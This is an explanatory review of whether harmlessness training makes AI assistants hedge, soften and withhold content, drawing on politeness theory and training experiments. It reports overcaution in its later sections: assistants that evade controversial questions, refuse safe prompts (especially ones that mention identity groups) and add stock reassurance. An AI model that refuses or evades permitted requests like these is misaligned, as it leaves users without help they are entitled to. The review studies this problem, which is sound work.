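# Does harmlessness training make language models hedge, save face and say less?

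## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. Developers turn such a model into an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, by training it further, partly to give useful answers and partly to avoid harmful, offensive or dangerous output. Training a model to avoid such output is called harmlessness training. Many users complain that assistants write cautious, conciliatory prose that commits to little. A common explanation is that a model that learns to avoid offence and damage through harmlessness training also learns to avoid saying much.

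Take an invented case. A tenant moves out after six years, and the landlord wants to keep the deposit because the paint has faded. The tenant asks an assistant whether he can do that. One possible answer:

> Probably not. In most places a landlord can deduct for damage but not for ordinary wear, and paint that fades over six years is wear. You can ask him in writing for an itemised list of deductions and give him a date to repay you. If he refuses, you can go to small claims court.

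Another possible answer:

> I'm sorry you're dealing with this; deposit disputes can be really stressful. Faded paint might possibly count as wear and tear in some situations. I'm not a lawyer, so please don't treat this as legal advice. Tenants and landlords often see these things differently, and both perspectives are understandable. You may want to look at your lease and perhaps talk to a local professional.

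| Words in the second answer | Softening device |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry you're dealing with this" | Social softening: sympathy ahead of the substance |
| "might possibly", "in some situations" | Epistemic hedges, stacked on one claim |
| "I'm not a lawyer" | Disclaimer |
| "both perspectives are understandable" | Neutrality, on a point where the usual rule is fairly clear |
| "You may want to", "perhaps" | Social softening: an instruction turned into an option |
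| The answer as a whole | Evasion: no verdict on whether he can keep the money |

The first answer also hedges, with "probably" and "in most places." Both hedges are justified, because deposit law varies and the tenant may have left out some other damage. Counting hedge words would therefore be a poor test of the complaint. The count would also include the "perhaps" in the last sentence of the second answer, but that word only makes the advice less bossy and doesn't express doubt.

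### Kinds of softening

An epistemic hedge signals doubt about whether a claim is true. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) traces the idea to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that belonging to a category is a matter of degree and that hedges make things "fuzzier" or "less fuzzy". It also cites Bruce Fraser's later point that hedges let speakers show how committed they are to the truth of a statement. On this view, a hedge carries information, and leaving it out can mislead.

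Social softening does not require uncertainty. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith discuss a person whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not necessarily claim that nothing could have helped, but it can point out that hindsight brings a clarity nobody had at the time. This reply is gentle without changing the facts. Theories of politeness describe this as protecting the hearer's face, or public self-image.

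Disclaimers limit the speaker's authority or responsibility without weakening the claim, so "I'm not a lawyer, but he can't keep it" is still a firm answer. Neutrality on a contested question deliberately withholds a verdict, often after a full account of the arguments. An evasive answer also withholds the verdict, but it neither engages with the question nor openly refuses to answer it. A user who gets an open refusal at least knows to look elsewhere.

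Developers want some of these behaviors and not others. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to keep its personal opinions on topics such as abortion to itself by default. They also reject unnecessary disclaimers and caveats and "wishy-washy" answers where no caution is needed, and they call deliberately vague answers that dodge controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice". A researcher who scored Claude on a single scale of caution would mark it down for withholding those opinions, which follows the instructions, as well as for hedging needlessly, which breaks them.

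OpenAI makes similar distinctions. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the company's public description of intended model behaviour, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). It deals with harmful instructions separately, through refusal or "safe completion". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that safety boundaries, personality and the calibrated expression of uncertainty often need different training techniques and fail in different ways. If that is right, we can infer little about flattery from a finding about disclaimers, and little about hedges from a finding about either.

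### Four claims in one

The complaint contains four claims, which involve two terms. A base model has learned only to predict text, and a tuned model has also gone through post-training, which is all the training that follows.

1. Tuned models soften more than base models do.
2. The softening protects somebody's face.
3. The answers carry less content.
4. Harmlessness training is the cause.

Any of the first three can hold without the others. Adding the second answer's sympathy to the start of the first answer's advice would soften the reply to the tenant without removing anything. "Check your lease" is blunt and unhedged but contains almost no information. An answer can also lose content by lecturing, as in an example from OpenAI's account of the Model Spec, where a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to help with the plan right away, and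 it marks as a violation an answer that starts with ethical questions the founder ought to face, which deleting hedges would not fix.

Counting polite phrases is not enough to test the claim about face. Softening that comes from doubt should increase as the facts become less clear, while softening that protects face should increase as the news gets worse for the person asking, even when the facts are equally clear. For example, a poet should get gentler feedback on her own bad poem than on a stranger's. Softening may also protect the speaker's face. A disclaimer does little for the tenant's self-image but does more to protect the developer if the advice turns out to be wrong.

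Content is probably the hardest of the four to measure. A long answer can contain more facts in total but fewer per sentence, so the result can depend on the measure used. A reasonable test is whether an answer still contains a verdict, a reason and a next step once the soft wording is removed. Content can also shrink across answers if many users get the same reply, even though that reply may be informative on its own.

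The fourth claim is about a cause, and testing it requires some knowledge of how developers make an assistant.

### From base model to assistant

A base model given the tenant's question may well produce three more questions from the same imaginary forum, since web pages often continue that way. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that the model was trained only to predict text, so it reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately.

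Supervised fine-tuning comes first. The developer collects prompts with good answers, written by people or by another model, and trains the base model to imitate those answers. At this stage the model learns the format of an assistant's reply and picks up the manner of the example answers.

Preference data come next. The tuned model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and people or another model mark which is better. In the pipeline that *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes, a second model learns to predict those choices. This is the reward model. In the usual formulation it gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until the chance that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is about σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In reinforcement learning the assistant then generates fresh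 answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so the quantity to maximise is roughly

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

with β setting how tight the leash is. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, dispenses with the separate reward model. It adjusts the assistant directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

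The single score matters for the complaint because sympathy, a disclaimer and a correct statement of deposit law all affect it. If labellers favour gentle answers for any reason, including simply liking them, training will produce gentle answers even to questions that have nothing to do with harm.

### Where harmlessness training enters

Harmlessness training usually consists of some of the examples and preference labels in the stages above, rather than a separate stage. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) shows this training unusually clearly because Anthropic collected preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Crowdworkers compared answers for helpfulness in one set of conversations, and in another they tried to bait the model into harmful output and compared the answers for harm.

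Their paper also introduced training from written principles. The researchers began with a helpful-only model, one post-trained for helpfulness without harmlessness data, and gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They then told the model to criticise its answer under a principle and rewrite it. In one example, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommended an app. When rewriting its answer, the model called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers sampled four such rounds per prompt, drawing at random from 16 principles, and fine-tuned a base model on the rewrites and ordinary helpful answers. In the next stage, a model instead of a person chose the less harmful of two answers. The researchers trained one reward model on these choices and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it in reinforcement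 learning.

One principle for those choices is to pick the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", so the harmlessness label partly rewards politeness. It would therefore hardly be a side effect if a model trained this way became more polite, but it would be one if the model's answers lost content.

Written principles now play a larger part in training. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the current constitution to write synthetic conversations, produce responses that fit its values and rank possible responses, all of which can be used to train later models. Since the constitution covers honesty and helpfulness as well as harm, an outsider can no longer identify a separate set of harmlessness data.

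In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the full training data for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their figures show that little of the data for the Instruct version, which answers without a long reasoning trace, carries a safety label.

| Stage of Olmo 3 Instruct | Prompts | Safety prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,152,112 | 110,295 | 5.1% |
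| Direct preference optimization | 259,922 | 26,671 | 10.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 171,950 | no safety category | – |

Mathematics, code, science, tool use and ordinary chat make up most of the rest. A small share of safety examples could still matter, because training on a narrow behaviour can affect behaviour elsewhere. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model that learns always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even where that does the person no good, might conclude that it cares more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs. This is a conjecture about how models generalise, but it offers a way for safety examples to affect an answer about faded paint, which the fourth claim requires.

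### Isolating the harmlessness part

The easiest comparison is between a base model and its tuned version. It can support the first claim and, with suitable measures, the second and third, but it tests all of post-training at once. If Olmo 3 Instruct hedged more than its base model, the safety prompts might be responsible. So might the fine-tuning answers, some of which came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, or the preference pairs, many of which contrast a large model's answer with a small one's. To make the model more concise, Ettinger and colleagues also limited how much longer a preferred chat answer could be than the rejected one. During reinforcement learning, they had another language model grade open-ended chat for quality. Apart from the safety prompts, all of these could change the prose without being intended to reduce harm.

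Comparing checkpoints from successive training stages helps narrow down where a behavior arises. Several open model families now allow this. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models with downloadable checkpoints for the base model, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final version. But a change between two checkpoints reflects the combined effect of all the training between them. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which follows twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints, notes that released checkpoints differ in data and objectives, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning training. One remedy is to rerun a stage with different data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) does this for Olmo 3's DPO stage, training separately on each of its two main sources of preference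 pairs.

The cleanest way to test the effect of harmlessness training is to train two models from the same base in the same way, except that only one gets the harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues trained such a pair, with a helpful-only model and an "HH" model that learned from both the helpfulness and the harmlessness comparisons. To test the complaint, both models must be asked ordinary questions like the tenant's. If the helpful-only model pads and hedges just as much, the cause is something else in post-training.

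Even this pair differs in more than one way, because the HH model is trained on extra data and those data come from conversations in which people were trying to provoke it. Training a third model on the same amount of extra but unrelated data would help rule out the effect of quantity. Harmlessness training also varies with what labellers reward. Labellers who reward canned non-answers to sensitive questions will teach evasion, unlike those who reward explained objections, so a result for one version of the training need not hold for another.

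In a related design, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) adds the same safety data to different starting checkpoints, changing only the checkpoint and the training framework. The data include sampled answers to benign prompts as well as harmful ones, so a safety dataset can itself shape how a model answers harmless questions, and the style of those sampled answers may matter as much as the refusals.

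Two problems could spoil any of these comparisons. First, safety data may enter before post-training begins. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) varies only the last stretch of pretraining, adding safety data to one branch, and keeps supervised fine-tuning and DPO identical. Base models may also have seen instruction data, which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put into the later training of the Olmo 3 base model. Second, a model can pick up the effects of safety training by imitating another model's answers. GPT-4.1 had been through OpenAI's own safety training before it wrote any answers for Olmo 3. A researcher could delete every safety prompt from the Olmo data and still leave in thousands of everyday answers whose tone comes partly from OpenAI's harmlessness training. If the softening remained after the deletion, harmlessness training could still be the cause.

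## What theories of politeness and hedging predict

Theories of politeness predict when people soften what they say, which words they use and whose interests the softening serves. These predictions can help a researcher decide what to look for when comparing the answers of a helpful-only model with those of one that has also had harmlessness training. Sociologists and linguists developed the theories for human conversation, so they may not apply to a program that learned from text, but they do turn "the model is too nice" into testable predictions.

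### Face

In *Interaction Ritual*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1967) defined face as the "positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" in an encounter. A man who reads his poem aloud at a party claims to be worth listening to. If the guests laugh, he loses face and will probably feel ashamed. The guests may suffer too, because people care about other people's faces as well as their own. Goffman therefore describes a rule of self-respect, by which people protect their own face, and a rule of considerateness, by which they protect everyone else's. This leads to what he calls a "working" acceptance, in which people outwardly agree with judgments they don't share.

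People normally enter a conversation for some purpose other than protecting face, and the need to protect face limits how they pursue it. On this view, politeness does not require an assistant to withhold the law on deposits from the tenant. Goffman also warns that face-saving reveals little about motive, since affection, pride and a sense of what others deserve can all produce the same polite words.

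### Brown and Levinson's strategies

Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, turned this idea into a theory of wording. They divided face into positive face, the wish to be approved of, and negative face, the wish not to be imposed on. Many ordinary utterances threaten one or the other. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face, a request threatens the hearer's negative face, and an apology threatens the speaker's own positive face. They call these face-threatening acts and describe a series of options for a speaker considering one. Suppose Ann thinks Bob's poem is bad.

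| Option | What Ann does | What she might say to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | States it plainly | "The poem is bad." |
| Positive politeness | States it with approval or solidarity | "You know I love your stuff, but this one's bad." |
| Negative politeness | States it while reducing the imposition | "I'm sorry, I may be missing something, but it perhaps doesn't quite work." |
| Off record | Hints | "Sonnets are terribly hard, aren't they?" |
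| No face-threatening act | Keeps the criticism to herself | "Thanks for reading it to us." |

The options further down the table protect Bob's face more. Negative politeness weakens Ann's verdict but still conveys it. A hint may not convey it, since Bob could take the remark about sonnets as sympathy. The University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009) says that an off-record speaker "cannot be held to a particular intent". An evasive answer from an assistant resembles the last row, except that the assistant usually still writes several paragraphs.

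Which option a speaker chooses depends on the weight of the threat:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the act is in their culture. The heavier the threat, the further down the table the speaker should go. The formula is better for ordering cases than for measuring them. Because it is a sum, a large favour asked of a sister can weigh as much as a small one asked of a stranger, and we can't tell from the polite wording alone which term produced it.

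Wikipedia provides some evidence for the power term. Soubki, Choi and Rambow (2024), in *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness*, used automatic classifiers to label about 1.3 million sentences from the pages where editors discuss their work. Administrators, who can block users and delete pages, wrote messages that ranked in the politest quarter about 5% less often than other editors. They also thanked people and apologised less. This fits the formula, although administrators may also have different things to discuss.

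An assistant talks mostly to strangers who give it instructions, so social distance (D) and the user's power (P) are fairly high even before harm comes up. The formula therefore predicts polite prose from any model that imitates human service staff, including a helpful-only model. Harmlessness training would have to add to this baseline, most plausibly by raising R, so that every criticism or unwelcome fact counts as a more serious threat to face.

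### Objections to the theory

Brown and Levinson based their account on English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, and claimed that it held for all societies. Critics included two scholars of Japanese. Sachiko Ide argued that Japanese speakers often use an honorific because the relationship requires it, whether or not the sentence threatens anyone's face. Yoshiko Matsumoto objected that negative face, the wish to be left alone, treats the individual as central, while Japanese society gives that place to a person's position among others. If they are right, some politeness is closer to grammar than to strategy, and an increase in W cannot explain it.

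Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, suggests that part of this dispute comes from confusing the everyday word "politeness" with the theoretical term. The same confusion can easily arise in language model research. A labeller who calls an answer polite may have noticed a "please", while the theory concerns how the answer affects somebody's face. Soubki and colleagues give the example of a Wikipedia editor who asks why somebody requested a second review three days after the first one failed. The question is phrased as a request for information, but it also challenges the other editor.

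Researchers disagree about whether a compliment threatens or supports the hearer's face. Brown and Levinson treat it as an imposition because it presumes that the hearer wants the speaker's approval. *Keeping Up Appearances* (Dutt, Joshi and Rosé, 2020), a study of people asking for charitable donations, counts compliments as support for the hearer's positive face. The two schemes would therefore classify a model's praise for every poem in opposite ways.

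Habit is perhaps the most serious complication in applying these theories to language models. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* explains polite speech by both how well a form serves the speaker's goal and how common it is in the community. In its experiment with an artificial language, the more useful form and the more frequent form could differ, and speakers in the baseline condition favoured the useful one. A language model learns from frequencies in text, so it may write "I'm sorry you're dealing with this" simply because people often open that way. A polite phrase in its answer is therefore weak evidence of any calculation about face.

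### Hedges and what they cost

Brown and Levinson treat hedging mainly as a form of negative politeness, but linguists have found other uses for hedges. In Lakoff's terms, "sort of" makes the category fuzzier in "a penguin is sort of a bird", while "strictly speaking" can make it less fuzzy. Fraser studied hedges such as "probably" and also sentences such as "I must advise you to write to him", in which "must" presents the advice as something the speaker is obliged to give.

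In his 1998 book on hedging in scientific articles, the applied linguist Ken Hyland distinguished hedges by whom or what they serve. Some, such as "in most places" in the advice to the tenant, make a claim more accurate. Others protect the writer. If a claim turns out to be false, a writer who wrote "these data seem to indicate" will look less foolish than one who wrote "these data prove". A third kind, such as "I would suggest", leaves room for the reader to disagree. "May" or "perhaps" can serve any of these purposes.

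Culture affects how people read hedges as well as how they write them. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages how confident a model seemed in answers with different wordings. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the least certain wordings than the others did, and Japanese speakers read less confidence into the most certain ones. The study had only seven to ten usable annotators per language, so the details could change with more annotators, but a model that translates its hedges word for word will probably give some readers the wrong impression of how confident it is.

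To judge what an answer loses when it is softened, we need a standard for what it should contain. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed one in 1975. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires and no more. Under his maxim of quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Calling a terrible poem good breaks the maxim of quality. "It wasn't amazing" is true but breaks the maxim of quantity, because Ann knows more than that. A needless disclaimer also breaks the maxim of quantity, because it says more than the conversation requires. An epistemic hedge that matches the evidence breaks neither maxim, and removing it would break the maxim of quality.

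Hearers can also infer some of what a speaker leaves out. If Ann says the poem "wasn't amazing" when she could have called it good, Bob may conclude that it wasn't good either. How much he can infer depends on what he knows about Ann.

### A mathematical model of polite speech

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, express the conflict between honesty and kindness as a formula. Ann has privately given Bob's performance between 0 and 3 hearts, and he asks her how it was. A simple version of Ann, which goes back to the earlier paper *Talking with tact*, cares about informing Bob and about making him feel good. The utility of an utterance is

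U = φ × ln P(true state | utterance) + (1 − φ) × expected hearts

The first part is the logarithm of the probability that Bob assigns to the true score after hearing the utterance. It is 0 if he becomes certain of the truth and falls steeply as he is misled. The second part is the score Bob then expects on average, so it rewards good news whether or not it is true. The weight φ runs from 0, for a speaker who is only kind, to 1, for one who is only informative.

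Suppose the performance deserves 0 hearts and Ann is choosing among three remarks. The second column gives the probabilities that Bob would assign to 0, 1, 2 and 3 hearts after hearing each remark.

| Remark | Bob's beliefs | ln P(0 hearts) | Expected hearts | U at φ = 0.8 | U at φ = 0.4 | U at φ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | −0.11 | 0.10 | **−0.06** | 0.02 | 0.08 |
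| "It wasn't amazing" | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.92 | 1.00 | −0.53 | **0.23** | 0.81 |
| "It was good" | 0.01, 0.09, 0.59, 0.31 | −4.61 | 2.20 | −3.24 | −0.52 | **1.52** |

"It wasn't amazing" at φ = 0.4 scores 0.4 × (−0.92) + 0.6 × 1.00 = 0.23. The blunt remark scores highest when φ is above about 0.53, the white lie when φ is below about 0.25, and the indirect remark in between. These thresholds depend on the units because the formula adds a logarithm to a number of hearts, so a scale of ten hearts would move both of them. For the same reason, a φ of 0.4 does not mean that Ann is 40% honest.

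The full model also penalizes longer phrases and lets the speaker's choices vary. It makes the probability of each utterance proportional to exp(αU), where a larger α means the speaker chooses the best utterance more reliably. If α is 5 and φ is 0.4, Ann will choose "It wasn't amazing" about 73% of the time and "It was terrible" about 25% of the time.

Repeating the calculation for the other true scores gives Ann's best remark in each case.

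| True score | φ = 0.8 | φ = 0.4 | φ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hearts | terrible | wasn't amazing | good |
| 1 heart | wasn't amazing | good | good |
| 2 hearts | good | good | good |
| 3 hearts | good | good | good |

Telling four equally likely scores apart takes 2 bits of information. If Bob knows Ann's φ, he gets 1.5 bits on average from her remark when φ is 0.8, about 0.8 bits when it is 0.4, and none when it is 0.1. At 0.1 she calls everything good, so she conveys nothing even though she never hedges. At 0.4, Bob can infer from "It wasn't amazing" that he got 0 hearts. The loss comes from "It was good", which covers everything from 1 heart to 3. A researcher who wants to measure lost content in a language model's answers should therefore check whether its answers to good and bad work still differ, which is a much better guide than vague wording in a single answer.

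### Wanting to look kind and honest

Real listeners have to guess how kind a speaker is being. Yoon and colleagues therefore add a self-presentational term for a speaker who cares about that guess. Their full formula is

U = ω_inf × information + ω_soc × kindness + ω_pres × ln P(φ | utterance) − cost

The weights ω describe what the speaker wants, while φ is now the balance between informing and being kind that the speaker wants the listener to see. In the information and kindness terms, the listener now also wonders whether the speaker is just being nice.

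The last table shows how the new term works. Suppose Bob considers all twelve cells equally likely and assumes that Ann always makes the best remark. "Terrible" appears in one cell, where φ is 0.8, so Bob would conclude that she is being blunt. "Wasn't amazing" appears in two cells, one of them at 0.4, so he would assign a probability of 1/2 to her balancing honesty and kindness. "Good" appears in nine cells, three of them at 0.4, so that probability would be 1/3. If Ann wants to look balanced, she should therefore choose "It wasn't amazing", even if she doesn't care how Bob feels. If she wants to look blunt, she should choose "terrible", and if she wants to look kind, she should choose "good".

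Yoon and colleagues tested the full model with 202 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant read twelve scenarios covering every combination of four scores and three goals, and chose the speaker's words by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the speaker wanted to be both kind and informative, participants used more negation for bad performances than when the speaker had only one of those goals. Their typical choices for 0 hearts were "It wasn't terrible" and "It wasn't bad", which are false of a terrible performance. Only the full model predicted a strong preference for these remarks.

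| Goal given to participants | Information weight | Kindness weight | Self-presentation weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Be both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

Self-presentation has the largest weight in every condition, though the researchers never mentioned it to participants and inferred it from their choices. Removing it worsened the model's fit more than removing kindness did, and a model with only information and self-presentation explained 96% of the variance, against 97% for the full model. This is decent evidence that some apparent kindness is concern for how the speaker looks. But participants were choosing among eight phrases on behalf of an imaginary character, Ann, and Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions make the test less realistic.

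### Rival predictions for a speaker trained to avoid harm

Training a model to "avoid harm" should affect its prose differently depending on whether that means not hurting the listener, avoiding blame when something goes wrong, or opposing harm that someone else proposes.

If training teaches a model not to hurt the listener, R rises for every unwelcome remark and answers should move towards negative politeness. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) gives a good example: "I'm somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal". In the formula of Yoon and colleagues, such training would raise the weight on kindness. If the weight rises far enough, the model should go from softening its criticism to hinting at it or giving false praise.

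Training might instead penalise answers that could bring blame. The face at stake could then be the developer's, which Goffman's definition allows, since one person's good showing can reflect well on a whole profession. This predicts disclaimers, referrals to professionals, the hedges that Hyland associated with protecting the writer, and refusals, which Dutt and colleagues classify as a defence of the speaker's own negative face. All of these should become more common as the speaker's exposure to blame increases, even when the listener has nothing to be embarrassed about. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted the politeness model to language models in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. They suggested that harmlessness data might favour both kindness and self-presentation, so their hypothesis covers both predictions.

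A model that learns to oppose harm should become more direct when a user proposes something harmful. In Bai and colleagues' example about the neighbour's wifi, the model's rewritten answer openly criticised the user's plan. Lancaster University's summary of the linguist Jonathan Culpeper's work on impoliteness includes a category for face-threatening acts that a speaker performs directly and clearly even though face matters in the situation. Firm moral disapproval can come close to this. It may also boost the speaker's own positive face, as Soubki and colleagues say signalling virtue does. Similarly, in Yoon and colleagues' model, a speaker who wants to look honest is harsher than one who is simply honest.

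Changing one feature of a prompt at a time should help tell these predictions apart. The table gives the expected difference between a model with harmlessness training and an otherwise identical helpful-only model.

| Change to the prompt | If training protects the user's face | If training protects the speaker's face | If training teaches moral disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's poem gets worse | More softening | Little change | Little change |
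| The bad poem is a stranger's instead of the user's | Less softening | Little change | Little change |
| An error could lead to blame, but the facts are just as clear | Little change | More disclaimers and referrals | Little change |
| The user plans to hurt someone | Apologetic or indirect objection | Brief refusal that commits to little | Direct criticism with few hedges |

The third row needs care because questions with equally clear answers can differ in how much the answer matters to the user's safety. The maximum dose of a common painkiller matters more than the melting point of iron, so a considerate speaker might reasonably add what to do after taking too much. "I'm not a doctor" doesn't help the user in that way, so more disclaimers without more useful warnings would point to self-protection. The facts should stay equally clear in the other rows too.

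These differences may be hard to measure automatically. Soubki and colleagues trained a classifier that recognised impositions on the hearer fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.73 (1 is perfect). But it scored 0.04 on acts that assert the speaker's freedom, such as refusals, and 0.14 on self-promotion and signalling virtue. Those categories are the most relevant to the speaker's own face, so human coders would probably have to label them.

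The choice of prompts matters just as much. Harmlessness training could make a model gentler about poems, more defensive about medicine and blunter about crime. The average number of hedges across a mixed set of prompts might then stay about the same, even though the answers had changed in every category.

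## Training experiments that change the safety data or its aims

Researchers can test what causes softening by changing only the safety data in training. They have added such data, removed it and changed the behaviour it rewards. Most measured harm, refusals or overall quality, and very few counted hedges or apologies.

### How raters came to reward evasion

Before Constitutional AI, Anthropic had trained an assistant on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues later described a "significant tension" between the two. Models trained only to be helpful obeyed malicious requests, while models trained to be harmless became more evasive and generally less helpful. Bai and colleagues count both dodges and canned refusals, such as "I can't answer that", as evasive. The assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and once a user had made an objectionable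 request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation.

They trace the problem to the labelling. Crowdworkers had compared answers only for harm. Suppose a user asks which religion is the most violent. One answer goes through some history and explains why no simple ranking makes sense, and the other says "I can't answer that". A worker who looks only for harm may object to something in the first answer but has nothing to object to in the second. After thousands of such choices, a reward model will score the canned refusal highly, even if no worker likes being refused.

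Anthropic published these comparisons as the Helpful and Harmless dataset, and developers have since used it to train more than 200 models. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset. They sorted by hand a random tenth of the 42,000 conversations that workers had chosen as more harmless.

| Kind of preferred answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
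| Unhelpful: writes nonsense, repeats the question, doesn't understand it or asks for more information | 44.5% |
| Harmful: won only because the other answer was worse | 43.7% |

The 44.5% mostly shows how weak the models of the time were. It doesn't measure evasion, because an open refusal on safety grounds counts as acceptable here. Some of the "harmful" prompts were also innocent, such as one that asked what the assistant would write with alphabet soup. Only one person sorted each conversation, so the exact shares may be somewhat off, but a dataset is a poor guide to harmlessness when only about one in eight of its preferred answers is a good example of it.

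The auditors then trained three small, old models, chosen because they had no extensive safety training. They trained one version of each model on only the helpful part of the dataset and another on all of it. They tested both versions on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that resemble them.

| Starting model | Safe prompts refused, helpful part only | Safe prompts refused, all data | Unsafe prompts refused, helpful part only | Unsafe prompts refused, all data |
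|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 1.0% | 62.5% |

This is close to the ideal comparison of two models that differ only in harmlessness data, and the effect is large. The wording also changed, with "sorry" appearing in 20% of answers from the GPT-2 model trained on all the data and in 0.1% of those from the helpful-only version.

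Chehbouni and colleagues attribute those apologies to confusion rather than caution. The model had begun to produce answers such as "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking", probably because confused answers had won so many of the comparisons it learned from. If that's right, the harmlessness data did cause the apologetic prose, but face-saving had little to do with it. Some of the reported refusals may also have been confusion, because the auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

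The model had also learned to refuse more often when prompts contained certain words. The GPT-2 model trained on all the data refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, against 20% of safe prompts about older people. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part of the dataset than in the helpful part. When the auditors removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 such identity terms, the model's refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 34% to 23%. A tenant who mentioned his religion while asking about his deposit might therefore get a more guarded answer from such a model, even though the same law would apply.

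### Changing what the labels reward

One aim of Constitutional AI was to eliminate evasive answers. Bai and colleagues read samples of the model's rewritten answers and found that the first rewrite nearly always removed most of the harm and that the rewrites were rarely evasive. However, many of the model's criticisms of its own answers were inaccurate or overstated.

Reward models trained on human labels scored each successive rewrite higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness. The drop in helpfulness is in a sense a loss of content, but the prompts were attempts to get something harmful out of the model, so the most "helpful" answer was often one that nobody should give. Falling scores on these prompts are therefore little evidence of what would happen to advice on deposits.

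When a model then took over the labelling, the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each of two answers, A and B. If it gave A a probability of 0.8, they would train the reward model towards that probability rather than 1. The reward model's probability of preferring A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is an answer's score, so it matches the target when A scores ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, higher than B.

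The size of this gap affects tone. When the labelling model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, it usually gave one answer a probability close to 1. A probability of 0.99 requires a gap of about 4.6, which strongly rewards the assistant for writing more like the preferred answer. Bai and colleagues therefore kept the probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, which limited the gap to about 0.4. Without that limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

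Too much of this training made the assistant overly harsh with people who asked harmful questions and led it to add stock reassurance to most of its answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". In one example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The assistant firmly says no, calls the idea harmful, and then tells the user that it's normal to wonder and that they are worthy exactly as they are. We would expect harshness from training that teaches moral disapproval and reassurance from training that protects the user's face, but the same training seems to have produced both. The researchers judged that rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive answers helped.

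The researchers also changed the instructions for the people who evaluated the finished models. When two answers were equally harmless, raters were to prefer the one that explained its objection over the one that evaded. Under these instructions, the older assistant's harmlessness ratings fell during the later part of its training, probably because it was becoming more evasive and raters now penalized that. The researchers described the new assistant as "virtually never evasive", but this is not a count.

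We can't credit the improvement to any single change, because the two assistants differed in more than the aim of their labels. The new one started from the rewritten answers, and a model supplied its harmlessness labels. The raters in the new tests also came from a different company. Still, both assistants had harmlessness training, and the earlier one stonewalled users while the new one argued with them and then comforted them.

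### How much safety data is too much

Meta varied the amount of safety data while developing Llama 2-Chat (2023). It trained six versions on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. The safety categories included unqualified medical, financial and legal advice, so the training covered questions like the tenant's as well as questions about crime and hatred.

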